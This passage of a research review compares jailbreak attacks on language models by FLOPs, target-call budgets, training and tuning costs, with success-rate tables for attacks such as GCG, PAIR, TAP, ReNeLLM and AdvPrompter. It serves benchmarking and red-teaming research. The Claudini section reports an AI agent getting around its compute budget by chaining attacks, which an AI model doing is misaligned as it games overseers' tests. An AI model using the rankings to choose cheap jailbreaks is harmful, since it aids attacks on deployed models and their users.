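Wang and colleagues also investigated why prompting does better. They treated each rewrite of a prompt as an optimisation step and compared it with the other kind of step from the same starting state. The rewrites made better progress. The shared starting state matters because an attack that starts from a good prompt can otherwise look efficient even if its search adds little.

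### Testing the reasons for the disagreement

Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that random search and AutoDAN start from ready-made text, and that their FLOP counts leave out the work of preparing it. This could explain much of random search's lead. It can't explain why GCG beat PAIR, because neither used a prepared jailbreak. A prepared start also isn't enough by itself, since AutoDAN had one and reached only 22%.

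The template attack that won in Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments also consists of prepared text. The best attack in each of these two studies therefore began with a wrapper written by a person, and the studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The template attack then tried the next wrapper, while the other attack made random token changes.

The ten-step limit put GCG at a disadvantage. Ehghaghi and colleagues let it test 10 × 128 = 1,280 candidates per request, while Boreiko and colleagues allowed the usual 256,000, or 200 times as many. GCG changes one token per step, so ten steps aren't enough to replace every token in its starting string.

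Attacks written by language models lose fewer successes when the run is short. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded the step at which each attack first succeeded. For TAP, which develops several lines of prompts and prunes the weaker ones, 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, and few came after the third. PAIR's successes against Opus 4.8 were more spread out but still came mostly in the first two rounds.

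The limit therefore biases the final success rates in favour of prompting, but it can't have biased the 399.7 TFLOPs, because GCG passed 50% on Qwen2.5-7B within its ten steps. More steps might have made some of the infinite results finite. For example, GCG reached only 31% in ten steps on the Tulu 3 model after its first stage of instruction training. But the resulting figures would have been high, since they would include the compute for all ten steps already taken.

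The attacks' compute budgets also affect how to interpret GCG's lead over PAIR in the other study. On a seven-billion-parameter target with 100-token prompts, evaluating GCG's 256,000 candidates takes about 358,000 TFLOPs. PAIR could make at most 60 attacker calls and 60 judge calls, all to Mixtral. If each used 1,500 tokens, these calls would take about 5,000 TFLOPs counting only Mixtral's active parameters, or 17,000 counting all of them. GCG could therefore use 20 to 70 times as much compute as PAIR. The actual difference was smaller because GCG stopped early on some requests, but its higher success rate doesn't show that it needed less compute. Boreiko and colleagues mainly show which attacks succeed most often with a large compute budget. Compute to 50% risk instead identifies the attack that reaches that risk level with the least compute.

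PAIR succeeded on 97% of requests on Qwen2.5-7B with at most ten tries and a small attacker model. In the other study, it had up to 60 tries and a larger attacker model, but it averaged 13% and never exceeded 51%. The larger budget can't explain the lower success rate, so something else must have made the task harder in that study.

The two studies share no target, which explains part of the difference between their results. Boreiko and colleagues also gave every model safety instructions, which probably helped it recognise harmful requests written in ordinary language. But even on Vicuna, which has weak safety training, PAIR reached only 19% in their study, while GCG reached 70%.

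A more specific explanation is that the judges differ. Boreiko and colleagues used a judge that is given the original harmful request and decides whether the answer fulfils it. On 2,000 human-labelled responses, it matched the labels 92% of the time and wrongly accepted 4% of the harmless responses. The judge used by Ehghaghi and colleagues is given the attack's prompt and the answer, but not the original request, so an attacker model can be scored as successful by gradually changing the subject.

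One of the runs in their appendix appears to show this. The original request was about downloading pirated files without getting caught. After nine rewrites, PAIR had turned it into a request about downloading open-source software efficiently. The target gave a harmless answer, but the judge marked it as unsafe. GCG can't drift like this because it only adds to the request. Templates also keep the original request, so the problem doesn't cast doubt on their first place.

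A judge of this kind raises PAIR's measured success rate and also lowers its measured compute to 50% risk, because a false success ends the run. One example isn't enough to tell how often false successes happened. We could estimate this by rescoring the saved answers with a judge that sees the original request, which would take far less compute than repeating the attacks.

The case for low-compute templates is therefore fairly strong, at least on small open models without a safety prompt. PAIR's tenfold advantage over GCG is less certain. Wang and colleagues independently support it, but a much more convincing experiment would give both attacks the same targets and system prompt, use a judge that sees the original request, and let the attacks run for hundreds of steps.

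### From FLOPs to seconds and dollars

The claim by Ehghaghi and colleagues that FLOPs rankings carry over to time, energy and money is sure to hold only if one conversion factor covers every part of an attack. With different factors for different parts, the cost becomes

k₁F₁ + k₂F₂ + k₃F₃ + …,

where each F is the arithmetic in one part and each k is the price of an operation there, in seconds or dollars. The order can then change.

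Reading and writing need different factors, even on one processor. A model reads all the tokens of a prompt together, so it can load each parameter from memory just once. It writes one token at a time and has to load the parameters again for each one. Suppose a processor performs 100 trillion operations per second when reading and can load 1,000 gigabytes per second. A model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so writing one token takes 0.014 seconds. The model performs only 0.014 trillion operations in that time, so each operation takes 100 times as long as in reading.

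The table applies these speeds to one step of each attack. It assumes a judge that reads 500 tokens and writes one word, and a seven-billion-parameter PAIR attacker that reads 500 tokens and writes 100.

| Attack | TFLOPs | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 194.9 | 5.4 |
| PAIR | 19.9 | 5.1 |
| Templates | 11.5 | 3.6 |

GCG does ten times as much arithmetic as PAIR but takes only slightly longer, because almost all of its extra arithmetic goes to processing input tokens. If PAIR's attacker generated 150 tokens instead of 100, its step would take 5.8 seconds and PAIR would be slower than GCG, even though it would still do only about a tenth of the arithmetic.

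Batching largely reverses this. If the processor generates answers to 20 requests at once, it can use each parameter 20 times per load. If generating all 20 answers takes no longer than generating one, the time per request falls to about 2.1 seconds for GCG, 0.4 for PAIR and 0.3 for templates. The conversion factor between FLOPs and time therefore depends on how the researchers organised their runs as well as on the processor.

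Ehghaghi and colleagues report GPU-hours, all from one type of processor, that allow a rough test of the FLOP ranking. GCG took the longest, at 3 to 10 GPU-hours, and also used the most FLOPs. But its time rose only about threefold from the fastest run to the slowest, while the arithmetic in one of its steps rises about ninefold from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the seven-billion-parameter one. The hours can't confirm that templates need fewer FLOPs than PAIR, because both attacks took 0.5 to 1 GPU-hours.

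A second processor adds another factor, and so does storing the parameters with a different number of bits. The judge in these experiments used four bits per parameter instead of 16, which changes its speed but not its FLOPs under the formula.

Prices can also reverse a ranking by operations when a provider runs one of the models. Suppose attack P uses 10 TFLOPs on the attacker's own machine and 2 at a provider, while attack Q uses 2 on the attacker's machine and 8 at the provider. Q needs less arithmetic, 10 TFLOPs against 12. If a TFLOP costs one unit on the attacker's machine and m units at the provider, then P costs 10 + 2m and Q costs 2 + 8m, so P is cheaper when m exceeds 4/3. A provider's price covers idle machines, staff and profit as well as arithmetic, so a markup of a third is plausible. The provider may also have more efficient hardware than the attacker, which would lower m.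 For a closed target, nobody outside the company can work out m, because the FLOPs are unknown.

If one attack uses no more of any resource than another, and less of at least one, its total is lower whatever conversion factors are used. Each step of a template attack requires generating an answer and judging it, and each GCG step requires both plus a search. As long as the answers and prompts are about equally long and the template attack takes no more steps, it will use fewer FLOPs, less time and less money. The order of PAIR and GCG depends on the factors, because PAIR generates more tokens and GCG processes more input tokens.

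## Giving every attack the same number of calls to the target

The FLOPs of a closed model are unknown, but researchers can still compare attacks on it by limiting how many times each attack calls the target. Fair-ASR, a protocol proposed by He and colleagues, sets the same limit on target calls per harmful request for every black-box attack.

They chose target calls partly because testers can count them on any model and providers limit and monitor them. They also note that every black-box attack must call the target, while only some use an attacker model or a judge to steer the search. Attacks with equal budgets can still carry different risks of suspension, since providers can spot nearly identical prompts more easily than varied ones.

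### Two measures from the same run

Each attack stops at its first success or after B target calls, with every response in a batch counted separately. For each request, let c be the number of the first successful call, or B if no call succeeded. For n requests, the average number of target calls is

ATC = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n.

The protocol pairs this average with ASR@B, the success rate within B calls.

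Suppose an attack with a limit of 10 calls per request is run on four requests. It succeeds at calls 1, 3 and 8 on three of them and fails on the fourth. ASR@10 is 75%, and the average is (1 + 3 + 8 + 10) / 4 = 5.5 calls. The same run also gives the results for a limit of 5, which are an ASR of 50% and an average of (1 + 3 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 3.5 calls. He et al. set the limit at 100, so they could plot ASR for every limit from 1 to 100.

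Reading results for a small budget off the curve from a long run can understate what an attack could do with that budget. An attacker who knew that only five calls were available might use them differently from the first five of a hundred.

### Eleven attacks at up to 100 calls

He et al. tested 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests. The targets were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4o. Every attack that needed an attacker model used the same 7-billion-parameter model.

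On the smaller Llama model, TAP led Best-of-N by 34 requests after 5 calls (60.5% to 43.5%). After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by only 9 requests (96.0% to 91.5%).

The table gives averages across the five targets. The last column shows the total number of calls an attack made, including those on failed requests, divided by its number of successes.

| Attack | Most target calls | ASR | Average target calls | Calls per success |
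| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReNeLLM | 100 | 98.7% | 3.9 | 4 |
| CodeAttack (templates) | 8 | 90.7% | Not given | Unknown |
| CipherChat (templates) | 5 | 88.5% | Not given | Unknown |
| Best-of-N | 100 | 81.3% | 42.5 | 52 |
| TAP | 100 | 70.3% | 40.3 | 57 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 100 | 65.9% | 48.8 | 74 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 100 | 61.7% | 51.2 | 83 |
| PAIR | 100 | 60.8% | 47.8 | 79 |
| GPTFuzzer | 100 | 43.7% | 62.4 | 143 |
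| AutoDAN | 100 | 27.7% | 80.4 | 290 |
| DeepInception (templates) | 8 | 24.1% | Not given | Unknown |

On average, Best-of-N beat six of the seven attacks that use an attacker model, though it makes no attacker calls itself. But the average depends heavily on which targets are included. With 100 calls to the target, Best-of-N led TAP by 34 points on gpt-oss-20b and 48.5 on gpt-oss-120b, while TAP led by 30.5 points on GPT-4o and 1.5 on the larger Llama model. Without the two gpt-oss models, TAP would have had the higher average.

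One odd result also affects the order. Rainbow Teaming, another attack that uses an attacker model, succeeded on none of the 200 requests against gpt-oss-120b, but on 47% of the JailbreakBench requests against the same target. With a different attacker model, it succeeded on 22% of the HarmBench requests. The zero may come from a failed run. With a 22% success rate, Rainbow Teaming would have tied with TAP.

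He and colleagues repeated the test on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and ranked the eight attacks that can keep using calls up to the limit. Average success rates for five of them were:

| Calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
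| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM led at every budget, but the order of the other attacks changed with the budget. PAIR ranked third of the eight attacks at 5 calls and sixth at 100. TAP was ahead of Best-of-N at 10 calls, level with it at 30 and behind it at 50, so a comparison at a single budget could have favored either one.

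To see how much the choice of requests mattered, He and colleagues redrew the test set at random 2,000 times for two of the targets. The curves kept their general shape, although some attacks were too close to tell apart at some budgets. This check reuses the same responses, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if someone ran the attacks again.

In their appendix, they repeated the HarmBench test with a different attacker model. This change can't affect Best-of-N, yet Best-of-N's ASR fell by 6.5 points on gpt-oss-20b and by 2.9 points on average. If those figures come from a second run, chance alone can move a result by several points, which is about the size of Best-of-N's final lead over TAP on the smaller Llama model.

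### How the limit affects the average

Best-of-N succeeded more often than TAP on HarmBench but averaged slightly more target calls. Each failed request counts as 100 calls, so failures account for 29.7 of TAP's average of 40.3 calls and 18.7 of Best-of-N's 42.5. Dividing the remaining calls by the success rate shows that TAP tended to succeed quickly when it succeeded at all, averaging about 15 calls per successful request compared with 29 for Best-of-N.

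Raising the limit by one call increases the average number of target calls by the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded, about 0.30 for TAP and 0.19 for Best-of-N. If neither attack succeeded again, both would average about 46 calls at a limit of 120, and TAP would have the higher average at higher limits. An average number of target calls therefore means little unless the limit is reported with it.

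Readers can also use the rule for failed requests to check published figures. With a limit of 100, an attack that fails on 97% of requests must average at least 97 calls. In one appendix table, GPTFuzzer has an ASR of 3% on gpt-oss-120b but an average of only 61.4 calls. Five other averages in the appendix are also too low for their success rates, perhaps because some runs ended early and the program recorded only the calls they had made. The main HarmBench results pass the check.

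### Target calls against attacker calls

ReNeLLM looks by far the cheapest attack in target calls, but it makes many attacker calls before it first contacts the target. To show the trade-off, He and colleagues found the smallest target-call limit at which each attack reached a given ASR, and the average number of attacker calls it made at that limit. These are the results for an ASR of 60% on the smaller Llama model, with JailbreakBench requests:

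| Attack | Target-call limit | Average attacker calls | On the Pareto frontier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.46 | Yes |
| TAP | 8 | 16.59 | Yes |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.48 | Yes |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.14 | Yes |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.22 | No |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.61 | No |

One attack dominates another if it needs no more target calls, no more attacker calls, and fewer of at least one. PAIR dominates GPTFuzzer, for example, because it needs fewer of both. The Pareto frontier consists of the attacks that no other attack dominates. PAIR and ReNeLLM are both on it. PAIR needs about 10 fewer attacker calls than ReNeLLM, but its target-call limit is 12 higher. Someone who expects the provider to suspend the account after a few calls would choose ReNeLLM, while someone with a slow attacker model and their own target might choose PAIR.

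Which methods are on the frontier depends on the chosen ASR. At 90%, only ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming remain. ReNeLLM has a limit of 4 target calls and averages about 30 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming has a limit of 82 target calls and averages about 20 attacker calls. TAP also reached 90% but needed more calls of both kinds than either of them.

The columns aren't quite comparable, because the target-call column gives a limit and the attacker-call column gives an average. PAIR writes one new prompt for each target call, so an average of 7.14 attacker calls implies about 7 target calls, not 13. Adding the published columns gives 20.1 calls for PAIR and 18.5 for ReNeLLM, but using averages for both columns reduces PAIR's total to about 14.3. ReNeLLM is then cheaper only if a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker call. The published counts also omit judge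 calls and ReNeLLM's calls to a safety filter, so they understate the work on the attacker's side.

In another test, the trade-off almost vanished. On the larger Llama model, with HarmBench requests and a different attacker model, ReNeLLM reached 60% with 1 target call and an average of 3.83 attacker calls. PAIR needed a limit of 7 target calls and an average of 3.79 attacker calls to match it. PAIR stayed on the frontier because it saved 0.04 attacker calls per request, or eight calls over the test set. He and colleagues had changed the target, the requests and the attacker model together, so it isn't clear which change reduced ReNeLLM's calls so much.

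### What equal calls leave unequal

Calls can differ greatly in size. He and colleagues let ordinary targets write up to 1,024 tokens per call, and reasoning models, set to their highest reasoning level, up to 3,072. A hundred calls could therefore produce 102,400 tokens on one target and 307,200 on another. On the same target, a prompt that triggers long hidden reasoning uses far more tokens than one that gets a short refusal. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting calls doesn't measure tokens or prices. They also haven't extended the protocol to attacks that hold a conversation with the target, where each new call may include everything said so far.

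Fixed-template attacks have only five to eight templates each, so a comparison at 100 calls gives the other attacks at least 12 times as many chances. Even so, CodeAttack's first template alone succeeded on 62% of requests on the smaller Llama model, more than PAIR or Best-of-N managed in ten calls. If the JailbreakBench ranking had included CodeAttack, its average of 91.2% would have put it second at every reported budget from 10 to 100 calls.

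An attacker can keep using the same templates if the target samples its responses at random. Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepInception on Vicuna at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. Sampling one response per request gave an ASR of 32%, and sampling five gave 66%.

In the same experiment, the arrangement of calls may have mattered as well as their number. Nguyen and colleagues first compared DeepInception with a rewriting attack that ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and the rewriting attack won by 64% to 32%. When they cut the rewriting attack to a single search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five responses, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. Both attacks then had the same limit on target responses, but the rewriting attack had lost four of its five starting points along with most of its calls. The experiment can't separate the effect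 of fewer calls from that of fewer starting points, and it used only 50 requests and a single run.

The way PAIR's calls were arranged could also have affected its results under Fair-ASR. The original PAIR ran up to 30 short conversations, so a bad start used up only three rounds. He et al. ran it as one chain of up to 100 rounds. Between 30 and 100 calls, its ASR on JailbreakBench rose by only 11 points, while Best-of-N's rose by 19. PAIR might have gained more with fresh starts.

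AutoDAN had to change even more to fit a limit of 100 target calls. The version that Nguyen and colleagues ran could use the target's internal probabilities to evaluate 25,600 candidates per request. Its 27.7% result under the limit is therefore poor evidence of how well the attack works on an open model.

### An attack designed with the measure in mind

He and colleagues also propose their own attack, which succeeded on 85% of JailbreakBench requests on GPT-5 within 20 target calls, with an average of 7.19 attacker calls. They designed it to use few target and attacker calls, so its good results on their measures are unsurprising. This doesn't weaken the case for counting target calls, but it is a reason to examine the test closely.

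The limit of 20 calls favors attacks that succeed early. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Best-of-N's average success rate was only 7% by the 20th call and was still rising. In the earlier tests, it needed 30 calls to catch up with TAP. An independent test with a limit of 100 calls would show whether the new attack keeps its lead.

ReNeLLM also didn't dominate on these three closed models, where it averaged 35.3% within 20 calls, almost the same as TAP's 35.0%. This test used a different judge, but with that judge ReNeLLM still reached 96% on gpt-oss-20b and 83% on gpt-oss-120b, so most of the drop probably comes from the change of target models. Giving every attack the same number of calls doesn't ensure that a ranking on one set of models will hold on another.

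### Keeping each attack's published settings

Other researchers have also begun to compare attacks at equal numbers of target calls. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives all attacks within a subcategory the same call budget, because calls cost money and repeated suspicious ones risk detection. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports success rates at 5, 10, 20 and 40 calls. The average success rate of its proposed attack on five open models rose only from 84.4% at 10 calls to 86.8% at 40, but its success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 14% at 5 calls to 31% at 40.

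*Jailbreak Foundry* instead runs each attack with the settings from its original paper. It compares 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. It argues that a common budget might make an attack work differently from how it was designed, as it did with AutoDAN.

Using the published settings also makes it possible to check the rebuilt code. The project's rebuilt version of PAIR scored 64%, compared with 62% in the original result. If the budget had also changed, a mismatch could have come from either the code or the budget. Across the 30 attacks, the difference from the published results averaged 0.26 percentage points, but individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points.

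The drawback is that the success rates can't show which attack is more efficient. More than half of the 30 attacks construct a single prompt, while one of the others may try 20 rewrites. Attacks that revise their prompts after seeing the target's answers had the highest average ASR of any group, at 60.3%, and *Jailbreak Foundry* takes this as a sign that feedback helps. Extra calls could explain some of the advantage, but they can't be the only factor, because on GPT-5.1 these attacks averaged 26.8% while attacks that try independent variations averaged 50.9%.

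Fair-ASR therefore makes attacks easier to compare with each other, while *Jailbreak Foundry* keeps each attack consistent with its original paper. A researcher could do both by running an attack at its published settings to check the code, then running it again under shared limits.

*Jailbreak Foundry* partly makes up for the unequal budgets by plotting ASR against mean tokens per query. PAIR and GTA, an attack that holds a conversation with the target, had high success rates but used far more tokens than most. ReNeLLM was among the attacks that did well with few tokens. The slides for a *Jailbreak Foundry* talk at the machine-learning conference ICML describe cost as "context, not the claim" and leave selecting attacks by budget to future work.

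The explanation of the plot doesn't specify whose tokens it counts. The project's software records token use for the models it calls, so the count could include the attacker model's tokens or only the target's. Elsewhere the paper gives each "query" a budget of attempts, so a query is one harmful request and the figures are probably totals per request.

Counting the attacker model's tokens could change the ranking. In the invented example from the start, the rewriting attack uses 8,000 tokens on the target and 52,000 on the attacker model, while the sampling attack uses 200,000, all on the target. The sampling attack therefore uses 25 times as many tokens as the rewriting attack if only the target's tokens are counted, but only about three times as many if the attacker model's are included.

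The same uncertainty affects ReNeLLM, which appears to use few tokens in this plot but needed the most attacker calls of any attack on the frontier in the Fair-ASR test. The plot could be leaving out attacker tokens, or ReNeLLM's attacker calls could be shorter than those of PAIR, whose attacker model has to reread earlier attempts. Separate token totals for the target and the attacker model would show which explanation is right.

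## Costs paid before the attack starts

A limit on target calls excludes work done before the attacker first contacts the target, which for some attackers is most of the work. They may spend a day training a model to write prompts, or try hundreds of versions of a search, and then need only a few calls per request.

Let F be this one-off cost, v the cost of each request after it, and n the number of requests. The total cost is F + nv, so the average cost per request is

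F/n + v.

The formula works in minutes, FLOPs or dollars, provided that F and v use the same unit. Suppose that an untrained attack has no one-off cost but costs u per request. The trained attack is cheaper on average when F/n + v < u, or

n > F / (u − v).

Suppose an attack costs F to train and v per request afterwards, while an attack that needs no training costs u per request. If v is less than u, the trained attack breaks even at n = F/(u − v) requests; otherwise it never becomes cheaper. The trained attack's average cost over n requests is F/n + v, which equals 2v when n = F/v. A paper that quotes only v therefore understates the average by more than half for anyone with fewer than F/v requests.

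### AdvPrompter's sixteen hours of training

In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write a jailbreak for each request without a new search. Training took an average of 16 hours and 12 minutes on two NVIDIA A100 processors for targets with seven billion parameters, and 20 hours and 4 minutes for targets with 13 billion. The trained model wrote a prompt in one to two seconds, about 800 times faster than existing optimisation-based attacks, according to the abstract.

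For comparison, GCG took 20.6 minutes per prompt and AutoDAN took 22.9. This AutoDAN is a gradient search, not the genetic attack of the same name in the earlier comparisons. The claimed speed-up compares only the time per request, since 20.6 minutes divided by 1.5 seconds is 824.

With training included, AdvPrompter has a fixed time F of 972 minutes and then takes v = 0.025 minutes per request, while GCG takes u = 20.6 minutes per request. The break-even point is 972 / (20.6 − 0.025) ≈ 47.2 requests, so AdvPrompter's total time is lower than GCG's from the 48th request onward.

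| Requests | AdvPrompter's average minutes per request | Speed-up over GCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 97.2 | 0.2 |
| 48 | 20.3 | 1.0 |
| 104 | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 21 |
| 38,880 | 0.05 | 412 |

With a test set of 104 requests, as in the paper, AdvPrompter is about twice as fast as GCG. The test set would need almost 39,000 requests for AdvPrompter to reach half the advertised speed-up.

The break-even point also depends on the target and the unit of compute time. For a target with 13 billion parameters, it rises to 59 requests. If each GCG search used one processor, counting GPU-hours instead of elapsed time doubles F. The break-even point is then 95 requests for the earlier target and 118 for the 13-billion-parameter one, which is more than the whole test set.

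Paulus and colleagues also give the factor of 800 for a different comparison, between AutoDAN and the search that produces AdvPrompter's training examples. The training data don't support that figure. Training made ten passes through 312 requests, with one search per request in each pass, so 3,120 searches fitted into 16.2 hours. That is at most 19 seconds per search, or about 74 times as fast as AutoDAN. In the corresponding sentence of their 2025 conference abstract, they kept "in seconds" but dropped the factor of 800.

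### Comparing one-off costs with each other

The same chart of generation times lists 5.6 hours for another version of GCG and 6.0 hours for another version of AutoDAN. These versions search for one universal string that works on many requests, so this time is also spent only once, but the chart puts it beside AdvPrompter's one to two seconds per request.

Universal GCG takes 5.6 hours of one-off preparation, and AdvPrompter takes 16.2. Universal GCG's finished string can be reused with no further writing time, so it takes less total time for any number of requests if each request gets a single try. Its success rate with one try on Vicuna-7B was also slightly higher, at 36.7% versus 33.4%.

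AdvPrompter takes less time overall than universal GCG when each request gets three or more tries. Each extra universal GCG string needs another search, and three strings take 16.8 hours, while AdvPrompter writes another prompt in seconds. With ten tries, AdvPrompter succeeded on 87.5% of the test requests on Vicuna, compared with 82.7% for universal GCG.

The break-even formula also assumes that both attacks succeed equally often. If the trained attack has success rate a and the untrained one has success rate b, comparing the cost per success gives

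n > F / (ua/b − v).

On Vicuna, the GCG version that searches separately for each request succeeded on 99.1% of requests. With ten tries, which take 15 seconds in total, AdvPrompter breaks even at 55 requests. On Llama 2, AdvPrompter succeeded on 7.7% and GCG on 23.7%, which raises the break-even point to 151 requests. These figures are rough because GCG's success rates come from the training requests and its time is an average over all the targets.

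Paulus and colleagues raised the Llama 2 result to 46.1% by first training AdvPrompter on examples found by attacking a different model. This preparation required 312 more searches and ten passes of training, which the 16 hours don't include. By the same formula, the break-even point would fall to 25 requests only if this extra work took no time.

The break-even point is proportional to F. *ProAdvPrompter* (Di et al., 2025) reports a 20% cut in training time on a Llama 3 model as one of its main results. With u and v unchanged, a 20% cut in F would lower the break-even point by 20%.

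### Ninth place or first

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of *JailbreakRadar*, reports that AdvPrompter took 1,324 minutes for 160 requests, including training, which made it the ninth fastest of ten attacks. According to a footnote, generating the 160 prompts took about 40 minutes. Without training, AdvPrompter would have been the fastest, since the next fastest attack averaged 338 minutes.

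Both ranks are correct, but ninth place is specific to a test set of 160 requests. The figures imply F = 1,284 minutes and v = 0.25. The table shows how the rank changes with the number of requests, using the times on the five open models common to all ten attacks. The ranks rest on the assumptions that the other nine attacks have no one-off costs and that their times grow in proportion to the number of requests.

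| Requests | AdvPrompter's average minutes per request | Rank among ten attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 25.9 | 10th |
| 160 | 8.3 | 9th |
| 300 | 4.5 | 7th |
| 500 | 2.8 | 3rd |
| 700 | 2.1 | 1st |

Chu and colleagues say that AdvPrompter's quick generation makes it well suited to large-scale attacks. That is true only if the training still works on the new requests. Paulus and colleagues say that, after training, new problems take little computation when they come "from the same distribution" as the old ones. In Chu and colleagues' test on five models, AdvPrompter succeeded on an average of 34% of requests, while sending the plain requests succeeded on about 40%. Chu and colleagues suggest this happened because they used a small attacker model and because their test requests differed a lot from the training requests.

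The count n should include only requests similar enough to the training set for the attack to work. An attacker who moves to a different kind of request may have to spend F again.

### A look-up table with no computing cost

Boreiko and colleagues count only the computation used to run an attack, and they note that this would make a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks a zero-FLOPs attack. Chu and colleagues similarly count hand-written prompts as taking zero minutes because other people have already collected them.

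Anyone could exploit this rule on a public test set. A full GCG search on a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 358,000 TFLOPs by the earlier estimate. Filling a table for 100 requests could therefore take 35.8 million TFLOPs, yet a later attack on those requests would be recorded as using no compute. If a share h of the requests is in the table and each of the others needs a search that uses compute u, the average recorded compute is (1 − h)u. Testing on requests that nobody could have prepared for makes h zero, so the recorded average is u.

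Attacks that start from prepared text, such as random search and the genetic AutoDAN, are a less extreme version of the look-up table. Boreiko and colleagues don't estimate how much work their FLOP counts miss for these attacks. In their experiments, random search with prepared text beat GCG by 89% to 28%. *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents try to design better attack algorithms, gives some idea of how much the text helps. It removed the prepared templates and starting strings from random search before comparing it with other methods, and random search came 27th of 33, while GCG came eighth.

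The comparison in *Claudini* doesn't isolate the effect of the prepared text, because it also used a different task, making models produce random sequences of tokens, and changed other parts of random search. Still, the size of the reversal suggests that much of the attack's strength came from work excluded from its FLOP count.

Boreiko and colleagues also argue that prepared text has limited value, since developers will probably train newer models to resist it. The hand-written prompts tested by Chu and colleagues fit this prediction. The most successful one worked for 99% of requests on Vicuna, 13% on Llama 2 and none on Llama 3 or 3.1. But random search with its template succeeded for 94% to 97% of requests on the four Llama 3 models Boreiko and colleagues tested. Meta released three of those models months after the attack became public, so developers don't always quickly train models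 to resist prepared text.

### The search behind a fixed budget

*Claudini* gives every attack algorithm the same FLOPs budget, using the estimate from Boreiko and colleagues. In its main comparison, each attack may use up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. This prevents an algorithm from winning just because it ran for longer, but the budget doesn't cover the search that produced the new algorithms.

In that search, an AI agent wrote an algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again, for 100 experiments. Each experiment consisted of attacks on five training examples, so the whole search could use

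100 × 5 × 10¹⁷ = 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

That equals the budget for 500 attacks. The search would double the average budget per attack for someone who ran 500 attacks with the finished algorithm, but add 1% for someone who ran 50,000.

The paper gives the most detail for a run whose agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Part of the search | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Experiments | 100 |
| Time per experiment | About 19 minutes |
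| Total time | About 32 hours |
| Processor time on five A100s | About 158 GPU-hours |
| Tokens used by the agent | 260 million |
| Agent's subscription | $100 |

The time and the FLOPs are consistent with each other, since together they imply that each processor averaged 88 trillion operations per second, or 28% of the A100's rated peak of 312 trillion. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the processors would cost about $320, or about $420 with the subscription. This total excludes the time people spent building the system and any failed runs.

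The agent's own computation is harder to estimate. *Claudini* sets no limit on the agent's tokens, and a fixed subscription fee is a poor measure of the computation used. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5.5. If it used 100 billion parameters per token and processed all 260 million tokens in full, the agent would have used 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about as many as all the test attacks combined. The true figure could be much lower, because agents often reread text that the provider has already processed and stored.

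Another search in the same paper used far less compute. It used one harmful request and a budget of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per attack, so 100 experiments with one attack each would use 10¹⁷ FLOPs, a third of the 3 × 10¹⁷ allowed for a single attack in the final test. Apart from the agent's tokens, the compute for this search is therefore negligible, while the other search used as much as hundreds of attacks.

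Late in one run, the agent also got around the compute budget by starting each attack from the finished result of the previous one. Each attack stayed within its 10¹⁵ FLOPs, but after about 50 attacks, the last result could have taken a total of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to produce. The researchers classed this as gaming the test, and it didn't help on new requests. The same problem arises when a published attack starts from a string found in an earlier search, even if nobody intended to hide the compute used to find it.

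### Unequal tuning

Tuning is another one-off use of compute, money and time. A researcher who proposes an attack may try dozens of settings for it but run the competing attacks with their defaults. The extra tuning is then missing from the reported totals, and it also makes the new attack look better by comparison.

*Claudini* automatically tunes 25 existing methods for 100 rounds each. The next table shows the average loss on five models for some of these methods. The loss measures how unlikely a model is to produce the desired text, so a lower loss means a stronger attack.

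| Method | Default settings | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG-LSGM | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

The best algorithms the agent designed scored 1.85. They led the best untuned method by 1.38 and the best tuned one by 0.66, so tuning removed about half of their apparent lead. Tuning only one of two methods could also reverse their order. Tuned GCG beats I-GCG and MAC at their default settings, although both are later methods meant to improve on it.

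The tuning still wasn't equal, because the automatic tuning used only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, whereas the agent developed its algorithms on three of the five models in the comparison. Settings chosen for one model can do badly on others. Tuning improved ADC's loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24, but the same settings worsened it on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89. Even with the broader search, the agent's two best algorithms had losses of 4.17 and 4.49 on Llama 2, much worse than tuned GCG's 3.05.

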